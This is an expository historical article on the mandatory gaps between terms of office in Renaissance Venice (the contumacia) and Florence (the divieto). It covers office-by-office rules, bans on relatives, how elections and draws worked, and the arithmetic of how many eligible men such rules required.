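# Mandatory gaps between offices and bars on reappointment in Venice and Florence

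## What were the Venetian contumacia and the Florentine divieto?

In the late Middle Ages and the Renaissance, the city republics of Venice and Florence had rules that kept men from holding the same public office term after term. The Venetian contumacia was the period after a term during which a man could not be elected to the same office again. The Florentine divieto was a temporary bar on taking office that applied to a man if he or a relative had recently served. Under either rule, he could return to office once the period ended.

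Divieto is the ordinary Italian word for a prohibition. Contumacia is the legal term for failing to answer a court's summons, and Venetians also used it for the quarantine of ships and travellers. The electoral sense is closer to quarantine, because a man had to stay away from office for a while even if nobody suspected him of anything.

Salmini (2014), in *Il Segretario alle voci*, a study of the clerk who ran Venice's elections, describes the contumacia as a waiting period that applied only in certain cases and varied with how long the office lasted and how sensitive it was. Salmini lists it among seventeen factors the electoral system had to take into account, along with minimum age, conflicts of interest and whether the candidate had a guarantor.

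### The two republics

Venice's head of state, the doge, served for life, but a set of councils left him less and less to decide. *L'Archivio di Stato di Venezia* (Da Mosto, 1937) traces the largest, the Great Council, to a body of "wise men" on record by 1141 and meant to restrain the doge's power. The Great Council's members were at first elected yearly. A reform of 1297 gave a continuing claim to those who had sat in the previous four years, subject to a vote in another council. From 1319, men whose title the state's attorneys had verified took their seats automatically at twenty-five. Membership had become hereditary, and the families inside formed the patriciate. Only their men could sit in the Great Council and hold its offices. There were fewer than 200 of these families, and the council had about 2,700 members at its height in the early sixteenth century.

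By then the Senate did most of the governing, and the Great Council's main remaining job was choosing who held office. Da Mosto lists the posts it filled, which ranged from seats in the Senate and the Council of Ten (the council for state security) to offices overseeing salt, grain, firewood and the wine duty, and included nearly all the governorships of subject towns. Salmini puts the total at about 831 posts, 550 in the city and 281 outside it. Including the Senate's own appointments, Venice was electing roughly a thousand people a year at the end of the fifteenth century.

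Florence had no closed class of this kind. Political rights there came through the guilds, the associations of merchants, bankers and craftsmen. The chief executive body was the Signoria, made up of eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice, who lived in the government palace during their two-month term. Two colleges advised them, the Twelve, who sat for three months, and the Sixteen, who sat for four. Florentines called the three bodies together the Tre Maggiori, the three leading offices. With such short terms, the city had 150 places to fill in them every year, 54 in the Signoria and 48 in each college.

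The Florentines chose these men by lot. A committee first voted on which guild members were fit for office, a vote known as the scrutiny, and the approved names went into bags for a later draw. The Venetian gap limited whom voters could choose, whereas the Florentine one applied after the draw, when a man still under a divieto could not take the seat.

### The fears behind the rules

One fear was that a single man would take over. Many Italian cities had fallen under lords by 1300. In June 1310 two nobles, Baiamonte Tiepolo and Marco Querini, tried to seize power in Venice with an armed attack on the ducal palace. It failed, and within weeks the Great Council set up the Council of Ten to deal with the aftermath. Zordan (2024), in *L'ordinamento giuridico veneziano*, interprets the episode as showing that the danger came from the rulers, any of whom might hope to copy the lords of other cities,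 and hardly at all from the common people. In 1355 the Ten had a sitting doge, Marino Falier, beheaded for conspiracy. Florence accepted a French nobleman, Walter of Brienne, as lord for life in 1342 and had to drive him out the following year.

The doge was the obvious officeholder to restrain in Venice, but he served for life, so a mandatory gap between offices could not apply to him. The Venetians restricted him in other ways. Florio (2025), in *Immobilizzare il Principe, rappresentare lo Stato*, describes rules that obliged the doge to refuse gifts and homage and barred him from interfering in the elections of other bodies. Venice also created a magistracy to investigate each doge's conduct after his death.

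A family could get around a bar on one man's reappointment by passing the post from brother to brother or father to son. Florence addressed this within the divieto itself, while Venice used separate rules. Salmini records a limit of two candidates from the same house, and measures to stop cliques from forming in the government of subject territories. For instance, the councillors of Cyprus could not take part in electing the island's Lieutenant.

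The contumacia was probably also meant to expose financial misconduct, though this is a small inference from the auditing laws around it. Zordan lists officials whose only task was to audit the accounts of other magistracies. If an official succeeded himself, he kept his own ledgers, and anything he had hidden in them stayed hidden for another term. A compulsory gap put the ledgers in someone else's hands.

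### Four choices and their arithmetic

Anyone drafting a rule that requires a gap between offices has to decide how long a term lasts, how long the gap lasts, and which posts and people the gap covers.

Call the term *t* and the gap *g*. The best a determined office-holder can do is serve a full term, wait out the gap and return on the first day the law allows. Each cycle then takes *t* + *g*, of which he spends *t* in the seat, so his share of the time is at most

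*t* / (*t* + *g*).

Now suppose there are *n* seats to keep filled. Since nobody can supply more than that share of one seat, the number of eligible people must be at least

*n* (*t* + *g*) / *t*.

Ten seats with one-year terms and a one-year gap need 20 people, enough for two teams that alternate. With a two-year gap, they need 30.

| Term | Gap | Largest share of time for one person | People needed for ten seats |
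|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1/2 | 20 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 1/3 | 30 |
| 5 years | 1 year | 5/6 | 12 |
| 2 months | 1 year | 1/7 | 70 |

The effect of a mandatory gap depends on its length relative to the term. A one-year gap is a slight inconvenience after five years in office but a severe restriction after two months. A city with very short terms, as Florence had, can therefore spread an office widely without a long gap.

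These figures are minimums, and real rules require more people for two reasons. The first is the timing of vacancies. With one-year terms and an eighteen-month gap, the formula gives 25 people for ten seats, but 25 are enough only if the seats fall vacant at staggered dates. If all ten change hands on the same day each year, a man who leaves office is still barred at the next changeover, twelve months later, and has to wait another year. His gap is effectively two years, so the ten seats need 30 people.

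The other reason is that eligible people may not want the job, and a mandatory gap removes the incumbent without producing a successor. Venice had this trouble for most of the fifteenth century. Salmini quotes a complaint in a law of 1437 that men were working through friends and relatives to prevent elections to posts abroad, and that governors whose terms had run out could not leave because no replacement had set off. In 1455 the Great Council moved elections to between three and five months before a post fell vacant, depending on the distance, and penalized men who evaded the duty with a fine of 200 ducats and five years' exclusion from all offices. By 1490 it was multiplying the penalties by five, but the problem persisted in 1530.

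Which offices a gap covers can matter more than how long it lasts. For example, if two boards of ten seats each had one-year terms and a one-year gap that applied only to the same board, twenty men could fill both indefinitely by swapping boards each year, and none would ever be out of office. If the gap applied to both boards, the city would need forty men, and each would spend half his time out of office. The contumacia was the narrower kind, a bar on returning to the same office. Zordan describes Venetian magistrates as spending their whole lives rotating from one office to another, as one would expect under such a rule.

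If one man's service bars his whole family for the same gap, the city needs *n* (*t* + *g*) / *t* families rather than that many men, however many men each family contains. Venice could not have applied this rule to every office. It had 831 posts and fewer than 200 families, so a limit of one post per family at a time would have left more than three-quarters of the posts empty, even with no gap. Florence could bar relatives because it had a wider pool of guild families and far fewer top seats to protect.

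### What a gap is not

A lifetime limit, such as the two elections allowed to a president of the United States, permanently removes people from the pool of candidates. With a gap, the twenty people in the first example can keep filling ten one-year seats until they die. If each person could serve only one term in a lifetime, those seats would need ten new people every year, which a closed class could not sustain for long. If each of Venice's 831 posts had lasted a year and no patrician could have held more than one in his life, the Great Council would have run out of eligible members in a little over three years. A gap also lets people who already know the work return to office.

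A mandatory gap also differs from a ban on relatives serving together, which lapses when the first relative leaves. Two brothers who may not serve on the same board at once may still follow one another on it, year after year, unless the gap after one brother's term also applies to the other. Florence had both rules. A man whose name was drawn from the bag could lose the seat because a kinsman had just left office, or because a kinsman's name had come out earlier in the same draw.

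Neither republic applied the principle to everyone. In Venice, the doge and the procurators of St Mark, who managed the church and its trusts, held office for life. So did the Segretario alle voci, the notary who kept the register of expiring terms and checked whether each candidate was still in contumacia. Salmini takes his life tenure as a sign that the Venetians wanted to protect him from pressure by the nobles whose elections he policed. Merelo (2023), in *It's a Doge's Life*, notes that long reigns were rare among the doges, which had much the same effect as a term limit, although reigns ended only by death and no law set their length.

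### Harrington's "equal vacations"

The English political theorist James Harrington, who admired Venice, later gave the clearest statement of the principle in *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, published in 1656 while England had no king. The book sets out a constitution for an imaginary republic that is plainly England. Its two foundations are rotation and a limit on landed estates. Harrington defines equal rotation as "succession to magistracy conferred for such convenient terms, enjoying equal vacations", arranged so that the whole body of citizens takes part by turns, through free election. He calls the opposite prolongation of magistracy.

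A "vacation" here is a gap between terms, and "equal" means as long as the term, so *g* = *t* in the notation above. Nobody holds a seat for more than half the time, and any body of *n* seats needs at least 2*n* people. Oceana's senate has 300 members who serve three-year terms, with a third leaving each year, so it needs at least 600 people.

Harrington's definition also requires turns in office to pass through the whole citizen body, which equal vacations cannot ensure. Six hundred men could pass the senate seats back and forth for a lifetime, each taking his vacation on schedule, while the rest of the country never served. A mandatory gap sets a minimum number of people who must hold office, but it doesn't require anyone beyond that number to serve. Whether more people serve depends on the electors, or in Florence on whose names went into the bags.

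Equal vacations survive in modern law. An Italian statute of 2017 on the councils of district bar associations forbids more than two consecutive terms, and lets a lawyer stand again once as many years have passed as the previous term lasted. The Italian Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to this ban in *Judgment No. 173 Year 2019* (2019), pointing out that limits on re-election apply to many public positions. The rule is looser than Harrington's because a lawyer can serve two terms in a row and then sit out the length of only one, holding the seat for two-thirds of the time.

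## How did the gap work in Venice, office by office?

Venice set its gaps one office at a time. Da Mosto's guide to the state archive gives a contumacia, or mandatory gap, for five leading posts. Each gap was at first as long as the term itself, which Harrington would have called an equal vacation, and two later became longer. For several other important offices, including seats in the Senate, the guide gives a term but no gap.

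| Office | Seats | Term | Gap before the same office | Largest share of time for one man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducal councillors | 6 | 1 year | 1 year, later 16 months | 1/2, later 3/7 |
| Council of Ten | 10 | 1 year | 1 year, later 2 years | 1/2, later 1/3 |
| Heads of the Ten | 3 | 1 month | 1 month | 1/2 |
| Zonta (extra members) of the Ten | 20, later 15 | 1 year | 1 year | 1/2 |
| Avogadori (state attorneys) | 3 | 1 year, then 16 months from 1314 | 16 months, from 1551 | 1/2 from 1551 |
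| Savi of the Council | 6 | 6 months | None given | – |
| Savi of the Mainland | 5 | 6 months | None given | – |
| Savi for maritime affairs | 5 | 6 months | None given | – |
| Senators | 60, plus up to 60 extra members | 1 year | None given | – |
| Doge, procurators of St Mark, grand chancellor, Segretario alle voci | – | Life | – | – |

The last column applies the formula *t* / (*t* + *g*) to each post.

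### The offices with a gap

The six ducal councillors sat beside the doge, who could not open official letters without them or answer an ambassador until he had agreed the reply with them. The Great Council elected them for a year, one for each of the city's six districts. The gap required before a councillor could serve again rose from twelve months to sixteen. If a district's seat came up every twelve months, a former councillor was still four months short of eligibility when his successor's year ended, and he had to wait for the next election. Each seat then needed at least three men instead of two. If every councillor also had to come from the district he represented, the minimum for the whole council rose from twelve men to eighteen.

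The contumacia barred outgoing ducal councillors only from the ducal council, so they could stay in government. From 1437, three of them moved for three months to the main criminal court, where they helped to preside. Da Mosto also lists ducal councillors among those who sat in the Senate after leaving office.

The Council of Ten had the strictest version of the rule. Its ten ordinary members had to be over forty and could hold no other office while they served. The Great Council chose them in several sittings each August and September. The gap was at first one year, however little of the term a man had served. Even a man who joined the day before the council's renewal could not sit on the next one. Otherwise, a man who filled a vacancy late in the term could have argued that he had not had a full year and stayed on for another. The gap later rose to two years, which raised the minimum pool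 for the ten seats from twenty men to thirty.

Every month the Ten chose three of their members as Heads. The Heads decided what business the council considered and carried out its decisions. They also supervised the prisons and gave audiences three days a week. After serving for a month, a Head could not hold the post again for a month.

The gap still let men return to the post often. There were 36 monthly places a year to share among ten men, an average of 3.6 months each, and the gap allowed any one of them to serve up to six months. Six of the ten could therefore have filled every place, leaving none for the other four. The rule did ensure that nobody set the council's agenda for two months in a row.

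The Zonta joined the Ten in 1355, during the trial of the doge Marino Falier. It began with twenty members who could only advise, and they gained a vote the next year. Members were senators over thirty who served for a year and then had to wait a year before serving again. This arrangement lasted until 1582, when the Great Council declined to confirm any of them.

The Avogadori were three attorneys who guarded the law inside the government. They could prosecute a ducal councillor and suspend decisions of the Great Council or the Senate that broke the law. At least one of them had to attend every meeting of the Ten. Their term grew from a year to sixteen months in 1314, but surprisingly, Da Mosto records no gap for them until 1551, when they received one as long as their term. If there was none before, then for more than two centuries an attorney could go straight from one term into another.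 An attorney who hoped to do so had a reason not to offend the nobles who would vote on his re-election. Da Mosto does not explain why the law changed.

### Senators, Savi and posts held for life

Senators probably did not have to take time out between terms. The Great Council elected sixty of them each year, and a further group, also called a Zonta but separate from that of the Ten, grew from twenty in 1363 to sixty in 1450. Da Mosto describes the Senate's membership in detail, down to the dates on which particular officials gained a seat, and mentions no contumacia. This doesn't prove there was none, but the other rules he reports all tended to keep experienced men in the chamber. Former ducal councillors stayed on, and the procurators of St Mark became permanent senators in 1453. Venice did have enough men for a gap, since 120 elected seats and a one-year gap would have required 240 senators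 in rotation, a small fraction of the Great Council.

The Savi, the ministers who prepared the Senate's business, are harder to judge. They were divided into three groups. The six Savi of the Council were the most senior and dealt with anything that might come before the Senate. The five Savi of the Mainland looked after the Italian territories. The five for maritime affairs had once run naval policy, but their post lost importance and came to serve as training in government for young patricians.

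All three groups served six months. Da Mosto gives no gap for any of them, though one may still have existed. He explains how they avoided replacing all their members at once. The Savi of the Council left three at a time, so that those who remained could teach the newcomers. The Savi of the Mainland left in alternating groups of three and two.

Venice's three courts of forty judges, one criminal and two civil, worked in nearly the opposite way to a gap, because a single election could lead to three consecutive posts. After the civil court was divided in two, the Great Council elected only the first forty. These judges then passed through the other two courts in turn without another election, ending in the criminal court, which brought a seat in the Senate.

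The governors of subject towns are hard to fit into the table. Salmini notes that gaps varied from post to post, and a single figure could mislead because these posts ranged from small island stations to cities such as Padua and Verona. Many of the posts for which Venice issued written instructions, most of them outside the city, lasted more than twelve months.

A few men held office for life. *Archivio di Stato di Venezia*, a more recent guide to the same archive by Tiepolo, Migliardi O'Riordan and colleagues, names the doge, the procurators of St Mark and the grand chancellor, who headed the state's secretariat, as the only ones. That is slightly too strict, because it omits the Segretario alle voci, and Da Mosto's list of the posts that the Great Council filled at the end of the republic includes some octogenarian deans with life tenure.

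The procurators were the most politically important exception after the doge. There were nine of them from 1442, and for a long time Venice limited which other offices they could hold. A law of 1388 let only one man from each of their three branches hold another public office. By 1569 two from each branch could serve as Savi of the Council. From 1516 the state also repeatedly sold the title, which carried a lifelong vote in the Senate, to patricians without special merit for between 12,000 and 100,000 ducats. At times there were forty procurators.

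### The secretary who kept the register

In Venice, the Segretario alle voci kept track of when each man left office, without which the gap would have been useless. *Voci*, literally "voices", was a Venetian word for elections, and the secretary also had to stand in the enormous hall of the Great Council and shout out the posts to be filled. Salmini notes that the diarist Marin Sanudo several times recorded a secretary who was too hoarse to do this.

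The rest of the work was clerical, and for several centuries the secretary did it alone. He kept the register and checked the age, kinship and contumacia of the roughly one thousand men elected each year.

Identifying a candidate took care because patrician families reused first names. Da Mosto's list of doges contains four men called Alvise Mocenigo, and names were repeated in every lesser office too. If the secretary confused two cousins, he might bar the wrong man and let the other return to office before his gap had ended. Each candidate's entry therefore had to include his father's name and sometimes his grandfather's. The same applied to his guarantor.

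The secretary also had to make sure nobody combined offices the law kept apart or had started a career in the church. Some categories were not obvious. Under a very old rule that never lapsed, the ducal councillors counted as governors rather than city officials, although they worked in the doge's palace.

The Segretario alle voci had no single rulebook to consult. Most Venetian offices had a *capitolare*, a volume that collected the laws governing them, but Salmini found no trace of one for his. The election rules were scattered through the volumes of the Great Council, the Senate and the ducal councillors, and new rules accumulated without making clear which old ones they replaced. Between 1253 and 1299 alone, the Venetians passed more than fifty measures on electoral procedure. An official collection of the laws in force, made in the early eighteenth century, included none of these measures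 and opened with a law of 1305. Salmini thinks the secretary probably relied on short lists of the essentials for each office, a few of which survive in the back pages of his registers.

The specialist post seems to have developed slowly around the middle of the fifteenth century. A text of 1437 still refers loosely to the chancellor or whichever notary had the task. By then Venetians had already been recording elections in registers for well over 150 years.

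Other officials helped enforce the rules. The Avogadori checked whether magistrates obeyed the laws of their offices, and collected the fines those laws imposed. They also kept the registers of patrician births, begun in 1506, and marriages, begun in 1526. Venice created these registers to protect the purity of the ruling class, but they must also have made it easier to tell whether two candidates were related. The Council of Ten policed electoral corruption. So many of the enforcers, unlike the secretary, were nobles who would soon be candidates themselves.

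Salmini considers the trust placed in this official the best guarantee of honest elections, and contrasts it with the repeated laws against nobles who arranged votes in advance. We can't tell from his formal duties how often a barred man was elected anyway. Salmini suggests using databases of recorded elections, such as *The Rulers of Venice*, to test ideas about how the system worked in practice. Researchers could use them to check whether the time between a man's successive terms matched the required gap.

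### What the rules did about relatives

Venice had several rules against families accumulating power, which are easy to mistake for a Florentine divieto. The Council of Ten could include only one member of any family, and no two members could be related. In elections generally, one house could put up at most two candidates, where "house" meant everyone of the same lineage and not just close relatives. The Great Council used several nominating committees for important posts, eventually four for the Ten, so without this cap a large house with friends on every committee might have supplied all the candidates.

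The doge's relatives faced extra restrictions for as long as he reigned. His kin and those of his sons could not become ducal councillors, since they would have been supervising their own relative. They also could not accept gifts or church benefices. From 1473, relatives of the contenders could not sit among the forty-one electors who chose a new doge, and no house could have more than one elector. But that year the doge's sons also gained the right to enter the Senate at thirty. In 1623 the Venetians limited the privilege to one son and one brother.

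A family's ties to the papacy could also count against a man. Salmini includes them among the conflicts of interest to check before an election. From 1674, the Senate kept a separate series of records for decisions on papal business that it took after members with such ties had left the room.

The councillors of Cyprus could not vote for their Lieutenant, and the same rule covered connected posts in other subject territories. It was meant to prevent officials from choosing their colleagues and so building a team that might have protected its own members, far from any supervision in Venice. Salmini calls such groups *cordate*, the Italian word for climbers roped together.

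On Salmini's and Da Mosto's evidence, the Venetian gap applied only to the former office-holder. His relatives were restricted only from serving or standing alongside him, so a man did not have to wait because his brother had just left office. Salmini's definition of the contumacia covers only the candidate's own return to a post, and the limit on families is a separate condition. Da Mosto likewise attaches each gap to the person who had served. There were so many laws that one on a particular post may have gone further, but it would have been an exception.

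The Venetian and Florentine rules, often described as the same, therefore differed in whether the gap covered a man's relatives. A Venetian family with three men over forty, all acceptable to the voters, could always have held a seat on the Ten. Each man could serve for one year, then wait out the two-year gap while the other two took their turns. This would have broken neither the contumacia nor the limit of one member per family. If the gap had covered relatives as well, the family could have held a seat for at most one year in three.

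### Refusals, penalties and exceptions

The contumacia kept out men who wanted to return to an office, but the penalties in Venetian election law were often aimed at men who did not want to serve. A patrician who refused election as ducal councillor incurred heavy penalties. A member of the Ten lost his seat if he missed three weeks of meetings, and a Head lost his post after eight days' absence. The five-year exclusion of 1455 for evading posts abroad was far broader than any contumacia because it barred a man from every office, not just one.

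Men still found ways to refuse. Salmini describes some refusals immediately after an election and others months later, and each meant holding the election again. Posts also fell vacant early because the holder had died, become ill or been elected to another post. Sometimes a conflict with the rules emerged only after the vote. A man who wanted the post but could not start at once could legally reserve his place, which kept the election valid until he took up the post.

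Rich families could also avoid expensive postings away from Venice by having members elected to the high office of procurator of St Mark, whose holders normally could not serve as governors or ambassadors. Members of the Querini Stampalia family repeatedly obtained election as procurators in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

The main sanction for breaking the gap itself was probably that the election did not count. Salmini lists the contumacia, alongside minimum age, among the conditions for a formally regular election, so a man still under it was not eligible. Neither that list nor Da Mosto's entries on these offices mention a separate fine.

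They do not mention a dispensation from the gap either, and Da Mosto stresses how rigorously the Ten observed theirs. Exceptions are still conceivable, because the Great Council could grant favours and the surviving decrees in the secretary's archive mostly concern particular people or situations. Venice also relaxed other rules of entry when it needed money. During the wars of the early sixteenth century it admitted nobles to the Senate in return for loans, twice in 1510 and again in 1525, and it revoked the arrangement in 1531 once the danger had passed.

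## How did the Florentine ban work, and why did it reach relatives?

Florence checked whether a man was barred from office only after he had passed a vote and his name had been drawn by lot. The city began choosing its leading officials by lot in 1328. A reform of 1343 fixed the main features of the system, which lasted, with two interruptions, until the republic ended in 1532.

Much of the evidence comes from the Tratte ("drawings"), the registers in which clerks noted the names drawn from the bags and what happened next. Brown University's *Florentine Renaissance Resources* offers them as a database, which David Herlihy began and R. Burr Litchfield and Anthony Molho completed in 2001. It has about 82,000 entries for the Tre Maggiori alone. Leonardo Bruni, for many years the city's chancellor, described the rules in a short treatise. He wrote it in Greek around 1440, after the Byzantine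 emperor and a party of Greek scholars had been in Florence for a church council. Ebbesen translates it into Danish in *Den 159nde statsforfatning*.

### From the vote to the seat

A wool merchant in Santa Croce who wanted to become a prior in the 1430s had to belong to a guild and be on his district's list of candidates. Santa Croce was one of Florence's four quarters, each of which had four districts.

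The next step was the scrutiny. By Bruni's account, the Signoria, its two colleges and certain other citizens met in the government palace and voted on the names one by one. A man needed two-thirds of the votes to pass. Bruni doesn't explain who picked the other citizens or what standards they applied. Ebbesen notes the omission because whoever sat on this committee could manipulate the list.

Most candidates failed the scrutiny. Klapisch-Zuber (2004), in *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)*, reports that only 677 of about 6,300 passed in 1391. In 1433, 2,084 passed out of a similar number, so the merchant would have had roughly a one in three chance. Florence was supposed to hold a scrutiny every five years, but Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* explains that the group in power could gain by delaying it, while a political crisis usually brought it forward.

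If the merchant passed, his name went on a slip and the slip went into a bag for his quarter. The Standard-bearer of Justice had separate bags. So did the minor guilds of craftsmen and shopkeepers, who from the end of the 1340s filled two of the eight priors' seats. (Under the Medici, the accoppiatori also chose which names could be drawn.)

The bags were kept in a locked chest in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. Every two months, a few days before a new Signoria took office, officials had the chest carried to the palace and opened it in front of the sitting government. A notary then drew the names, starting with the oldest bags still in use, because a new scrutiny did not cancel the results of an earlier one. The merchant could easily wait years for his name to be drawn, or die before it was. After the Black Death of 1348, officials had to open the bags and read out the names to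 find out who was still alive.

When the notary finally drew the merchant's name, officials checked whether he was eligible. If he was, he moved into the palace within days as one of his quarter's two priors. If not, the notary kept drawing slips until he had filled every seat with an eligible man.

The fate of a rejected man's slip depended on why he was rejected. Klapisch-Zuber writes that officials tore up slips when they disputed a man's qualifications, and the database has 206 entries of this kind for the Tre Maggiori. If a man was barred only for a time, his slip probably went back into the bag. In one note, the clerks describe a man they had listed as a tax debtor by mistake and then "put back". Some names also came out repeatedly over many years, although a man who had passed several scrutinies could have had slips in more than one bag.

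### The causes of rejection

Bruni lists four obstacles: age, kinship, recent service and unpaid taxes. Absence from the city was another, and so was a post the man already held. Brown University's *RDRAW Codes for the Tre Maggiori and Guild Elections* counts how often each result appears in the database. The commonest results for the Tre Maggiori, with a few rarer ones, were these:

| Result of the draw | Entries |
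|---|---|
| Took office | 33,150 |
| Under age | 19,109 |
| Dead | 13,813 |
| In tax arrears | 8,324 |
| Away from Florence for a long time | 2,263 |
| General divieto (mostly recent service or another current office) | 836 |
| Slip destroyed | 206 |
| Ill or otherwise unable | 199 |

The figure for the general divieto is far too low because the compilers left out most of the names rejected on this ground, according to Brown University's guide to the codes. Brown's notes on the registers also list missing material for 1348–49, for parts of 1352–76 and for 1402–04.

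Klapisch-Zuber's figures from draws for provincial governorships between 1339 and 1341 give a better indication of how often the bars mattered. The bars ruled out about 40% of the ordinary citizens whose names were drawn, and a third of the magnates, who were members of powerful families under special legal restrictions. The figures don't cover the Tre Maggiori, and Klapisch-Zuber counts tax debt and youth among the divieti, so recent service and kinship alone must have ruled out fewer men.

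Tax debtors went on a list called the *specchio*, or mirror. This was the only bar a man could end himself, by paying. He could presumably also avoid serving by leaving a bill unpaid. Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who dominated Florence from 1434, was on the list in both 1436 and 1440 when his name came up for the Sixteen. A check of the database found no coding error, and Brown University's *Getting started with searching the data file* suggests that Cosimo may have been avoiding the office, which richer families thought rather menial.

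The age limits were simpler. Priors and members of the colleges had to be at least thirty. Bruni gives forty-five as the minimum for the Standard-bearer, but Brown University's historians give forty. From 1429, men born after 1381 had to declare their date of birth to the magistrates who checked officials' qualifications. Before that, the clerks must often have relied on what families told them.

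### How long a man had to wait

According to Bruni, a man who had held a post could not hold it again for three years, and his relatives could not take office for six months. Two members of the same kin could not serve at the same time either.

Bruni was explaining the city to foreigners in a few pages and wanted it to look good, so these figures are probably a simplification. He gives one length of ban for every office and another for every relative, whether a brother or a distant cousin. Klapisch-Zuber describes many separate measures on who could hold which office, with the family restrictions aimed at particular posts. Brown University and Klapisch-Zuber both describe the kin bar as applying to relatives of men currently in office. Bruni extends it to the months after the relative has left, which the Venetian rules did not do. He is a good witness on this point because he was a serving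 or former chancellor for much of his later life, but he is the only one of the three to report it.

His wording also leaves unclear whether a former prior had to wait three years before joining the Twelve or the Sixteen. One career recorded by the University of Virginia suggests that no such wait was required. The man was a prior in September and October 1477 and joined the Sixteen in 1480, about two and a half years later. He sat among the Twelve in 1488 and again in the winter of 1494–95, was Standard-bearer at the end of 1496, and became a consul of the Wool Guild four months later. He returned to the Twelve in 1500 and to the Sixteen in 1504.

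He never returned to the same post in less than five years, but he twice moved between different posts in the Tre Maggiori in less than three. The second move came after Florence had suspended the draw, so only the first is much use as evidence about Bruni's rule. His dates also confirm the usual terms of the two colleges, which Klapisch-Zuber reverses. He spent less than two years out of twenty-seven in the Tre Maggiori.

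A man barred only from returning to the same post could still hold a different one. Klapisch-Zuber puts the number of places to fill each year at around 2,200, including those on the legislative councils and the provincial governorships. Some men, such as the merchant and diarist Buonaccorso Pitti, moved from one office to another almost without a break.

With terms this short, a three-year gap required many men. A prior who served one term had to sit out the next eighteen, so it took nineteen men to keep one seat filled and 171 to fill all nine. Even a two-year gap, the longest that the Council of Ten used in Venice, would have required 117. The same calculation gives similar totals for the two colleges, and it also applies to families if one man's service barred all his kin for six months.

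| Body | Seats | Term | Men needed with a three-year gap | Families needed with a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signoria | 9 | 2 months | 171 | 36 |
| The Twelve | 12 | 3 months | 156 | 36 |
| The Sixteen | 16 | 4 months | 160 | 48 |

The table treats each body as a single post. The Sixteen needed 48 families instead of 40 because all their seats changed hands on the same day, so a barred family had to wait two full terms.

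A three-year bar across all three bodies would have needed 487 men. The scrutiny of 1352, held four years after the plague, approved only 300. The rule would have been unworkable then unless older bags supplied the rest, which is another reason to think that Bruni's three years applied to one post at a time. By 1433, with 2,084 men approved, there would have been more than enough on either reading, even though some could not serve because they were children and others would soon be dead or in debt.

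### Why the bar reached relatives

Bruni writes that Florence shut some of its grandest families out of public office because they had too many followers and too much power. These were the magnates, whom the city had listed by family at the end of the thirteenth century and kept out of the Signoria from 1293. Florentine law already treated a whole lineage as a possible danger to the state. Bruni doesn't explain the temporary bar on relatives, but it applied the same thinking, much more mildly, to families that could still hold office.

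How much the kin bar restrained a family depended on its size. Suppose the wool merchant and five relatives were all eligible, and the family could choose when each of them served in one particular prior's seat. Under the three-year rule, each man could take one turn in nineteen. Without a kin bar, the six could together take six turns in nineteen, or 32% of the time. With a six-month kin bar, the family had to miss three turns after each one it took, so it could hold the seat at most 25% of the time. Each man would then serve once every four years, so the three-year rule would not restrict him further.

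The six-month bar on relatives would not have reduced the maximum share of turns a family of four could hold, because their own three-year gaps already limited them to four turns in nineteen. A lineage with nineteen eligible men could have held the seat permanently without the bar, but only a quarter of the time with it.

No family could choose its turns in an honest draw, so a more realistic model gives an equal chance to each of 600 eligible men in Florence, close to the 619 who passed the scrutiny of 1393. An ordinary family with six eligible relatives would then expect a seat in the Signoria about once every 22 months without a kin bar and once every 29 months with one. A very large family would lose a greater share of its seats. A lineage of thirty would expect nearly three seats a year without the bar, but about one with both the bar and the ban on serving together.

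Large lineages held a substantial share of the places in the bags. In the quarter of Santa Croce, the ten families with the most approved men had 20% of the approvals in 1391 and 31% twenty years later, according to figures Klapisch-Zuber takes from the historian Gene Brucker. The kin bar did not prevent this, because it limited how often a lineage could hold office but not how many of its men could be approved.

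### Who counted as a relative

Bruni names fathers and brothers and then says "a relative". Brown University refers to the immediate family, and Klapisch-Zuber to the lineage, meaning everyone descended from the same ancestor through men. The lineage was wider and could include cousins who hardly knew each other. None of the three mentions in-laws. The bar probably followed the male line, in which case ties by marriage would not have counted, and a man could have entered the Signoria the day after his father-in-law left it.

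A shared surname was the obvious sign of a shared lineage, but many Florentines had no surname. Only 36% of heads of household in the 1427 tax survey appear with one, compared with 83% in the office-holding records. Brown University's *A Note on Names* connects the use of surnames partly with the scrutinies and draws, where a surname helped to show which family a man came from. Clerks identified men without surnames by their father's name, and sometimes also by their grandfather's and great-grandfather's.

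People with the same surname were usually at least distantly related and usually went through the scrutiny in the same district, but there were many exceptions. By the fifteenth century the Ridolfi had three branches spread over more than one district, and the clerks wrote "Ridolfi" for all of them. The Alberti and the Alberti di Luca had no blood tie, and the clerks were careful to keep their names apart. If they had confused the two, an Alberti could have lost his turn because a stranger had recently served.

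Families also changed their names. In the best-known case, a branch of the Tornaquinci, a magnate family, became ordinary citizens under the name Tornabuoni to make themselves eligible for office. They were escaping a permanent exclusion rather than a six-month wait, but a second surname could in principle have helped with the shorter bar too, and several families had one. Some of the Niccolini appear in the records as Sirigatti, and some of the Dietisalvi as Neroni. Michelangelo's family appears as Buonarroti, as Simoni, or with no surname.

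It is unclear whether anyone gained an extra turn in office this way, and Brown University describes double surnames as little explored. It can't have been easy, because Florence had only about 40,000 people by 1430. The officials who watched the draw came from the same few hundred families as the men whose names were drawn, so they would have known who a Sirigatti's cousins were.

### "Seen" and "seated"

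Florentines called a man *veduto*, "seen", once his name had come out of the bag for an office, even if the officials then turned him down. If he took the office, he was *seduto*, "seated". Clerks recorded both, and being *veduto* became an honour in itself.

Part of the reason is probably that the draw made a man's success in the scrutiny public. Until then, his slip lay in a locked chest with hundreds of others. When the notary read out his name, everyone present learned that two-thirds of a committee had thought him fit to govern, even if he was then barred because he was too young or his brother had recently served.

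Being seen also had practical value for a man's descendants. Men whose fathers or other close forebears in the male line had been drawn could enter later scrutinies as *benefiziati*, a privileged group that the committee voted on separately from newcomers. Kinship with an office-holder therefore helped a man get his name into the bags, but it kept him out of office if his name was drawn while the ban on relatives applied.

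This gave fathers a motive to put forward sons who were far too young to serve, and they did so more often as the system developed. Under-age candidates are the largest group of rejections in the database, equal to more than half the number of men who took office. The most famous is Lorenzo de' Medici, Cosimo's grandson, who was born in 1449 and whose name was apparently in a bag by the time he was four. A notary drew it for the office of prior in 1454, when he was five. Officials rejected him as too young then and every other time his name was drawn for the Tre Maggiori, and he died in 1492 without having served in any of the three bodies.

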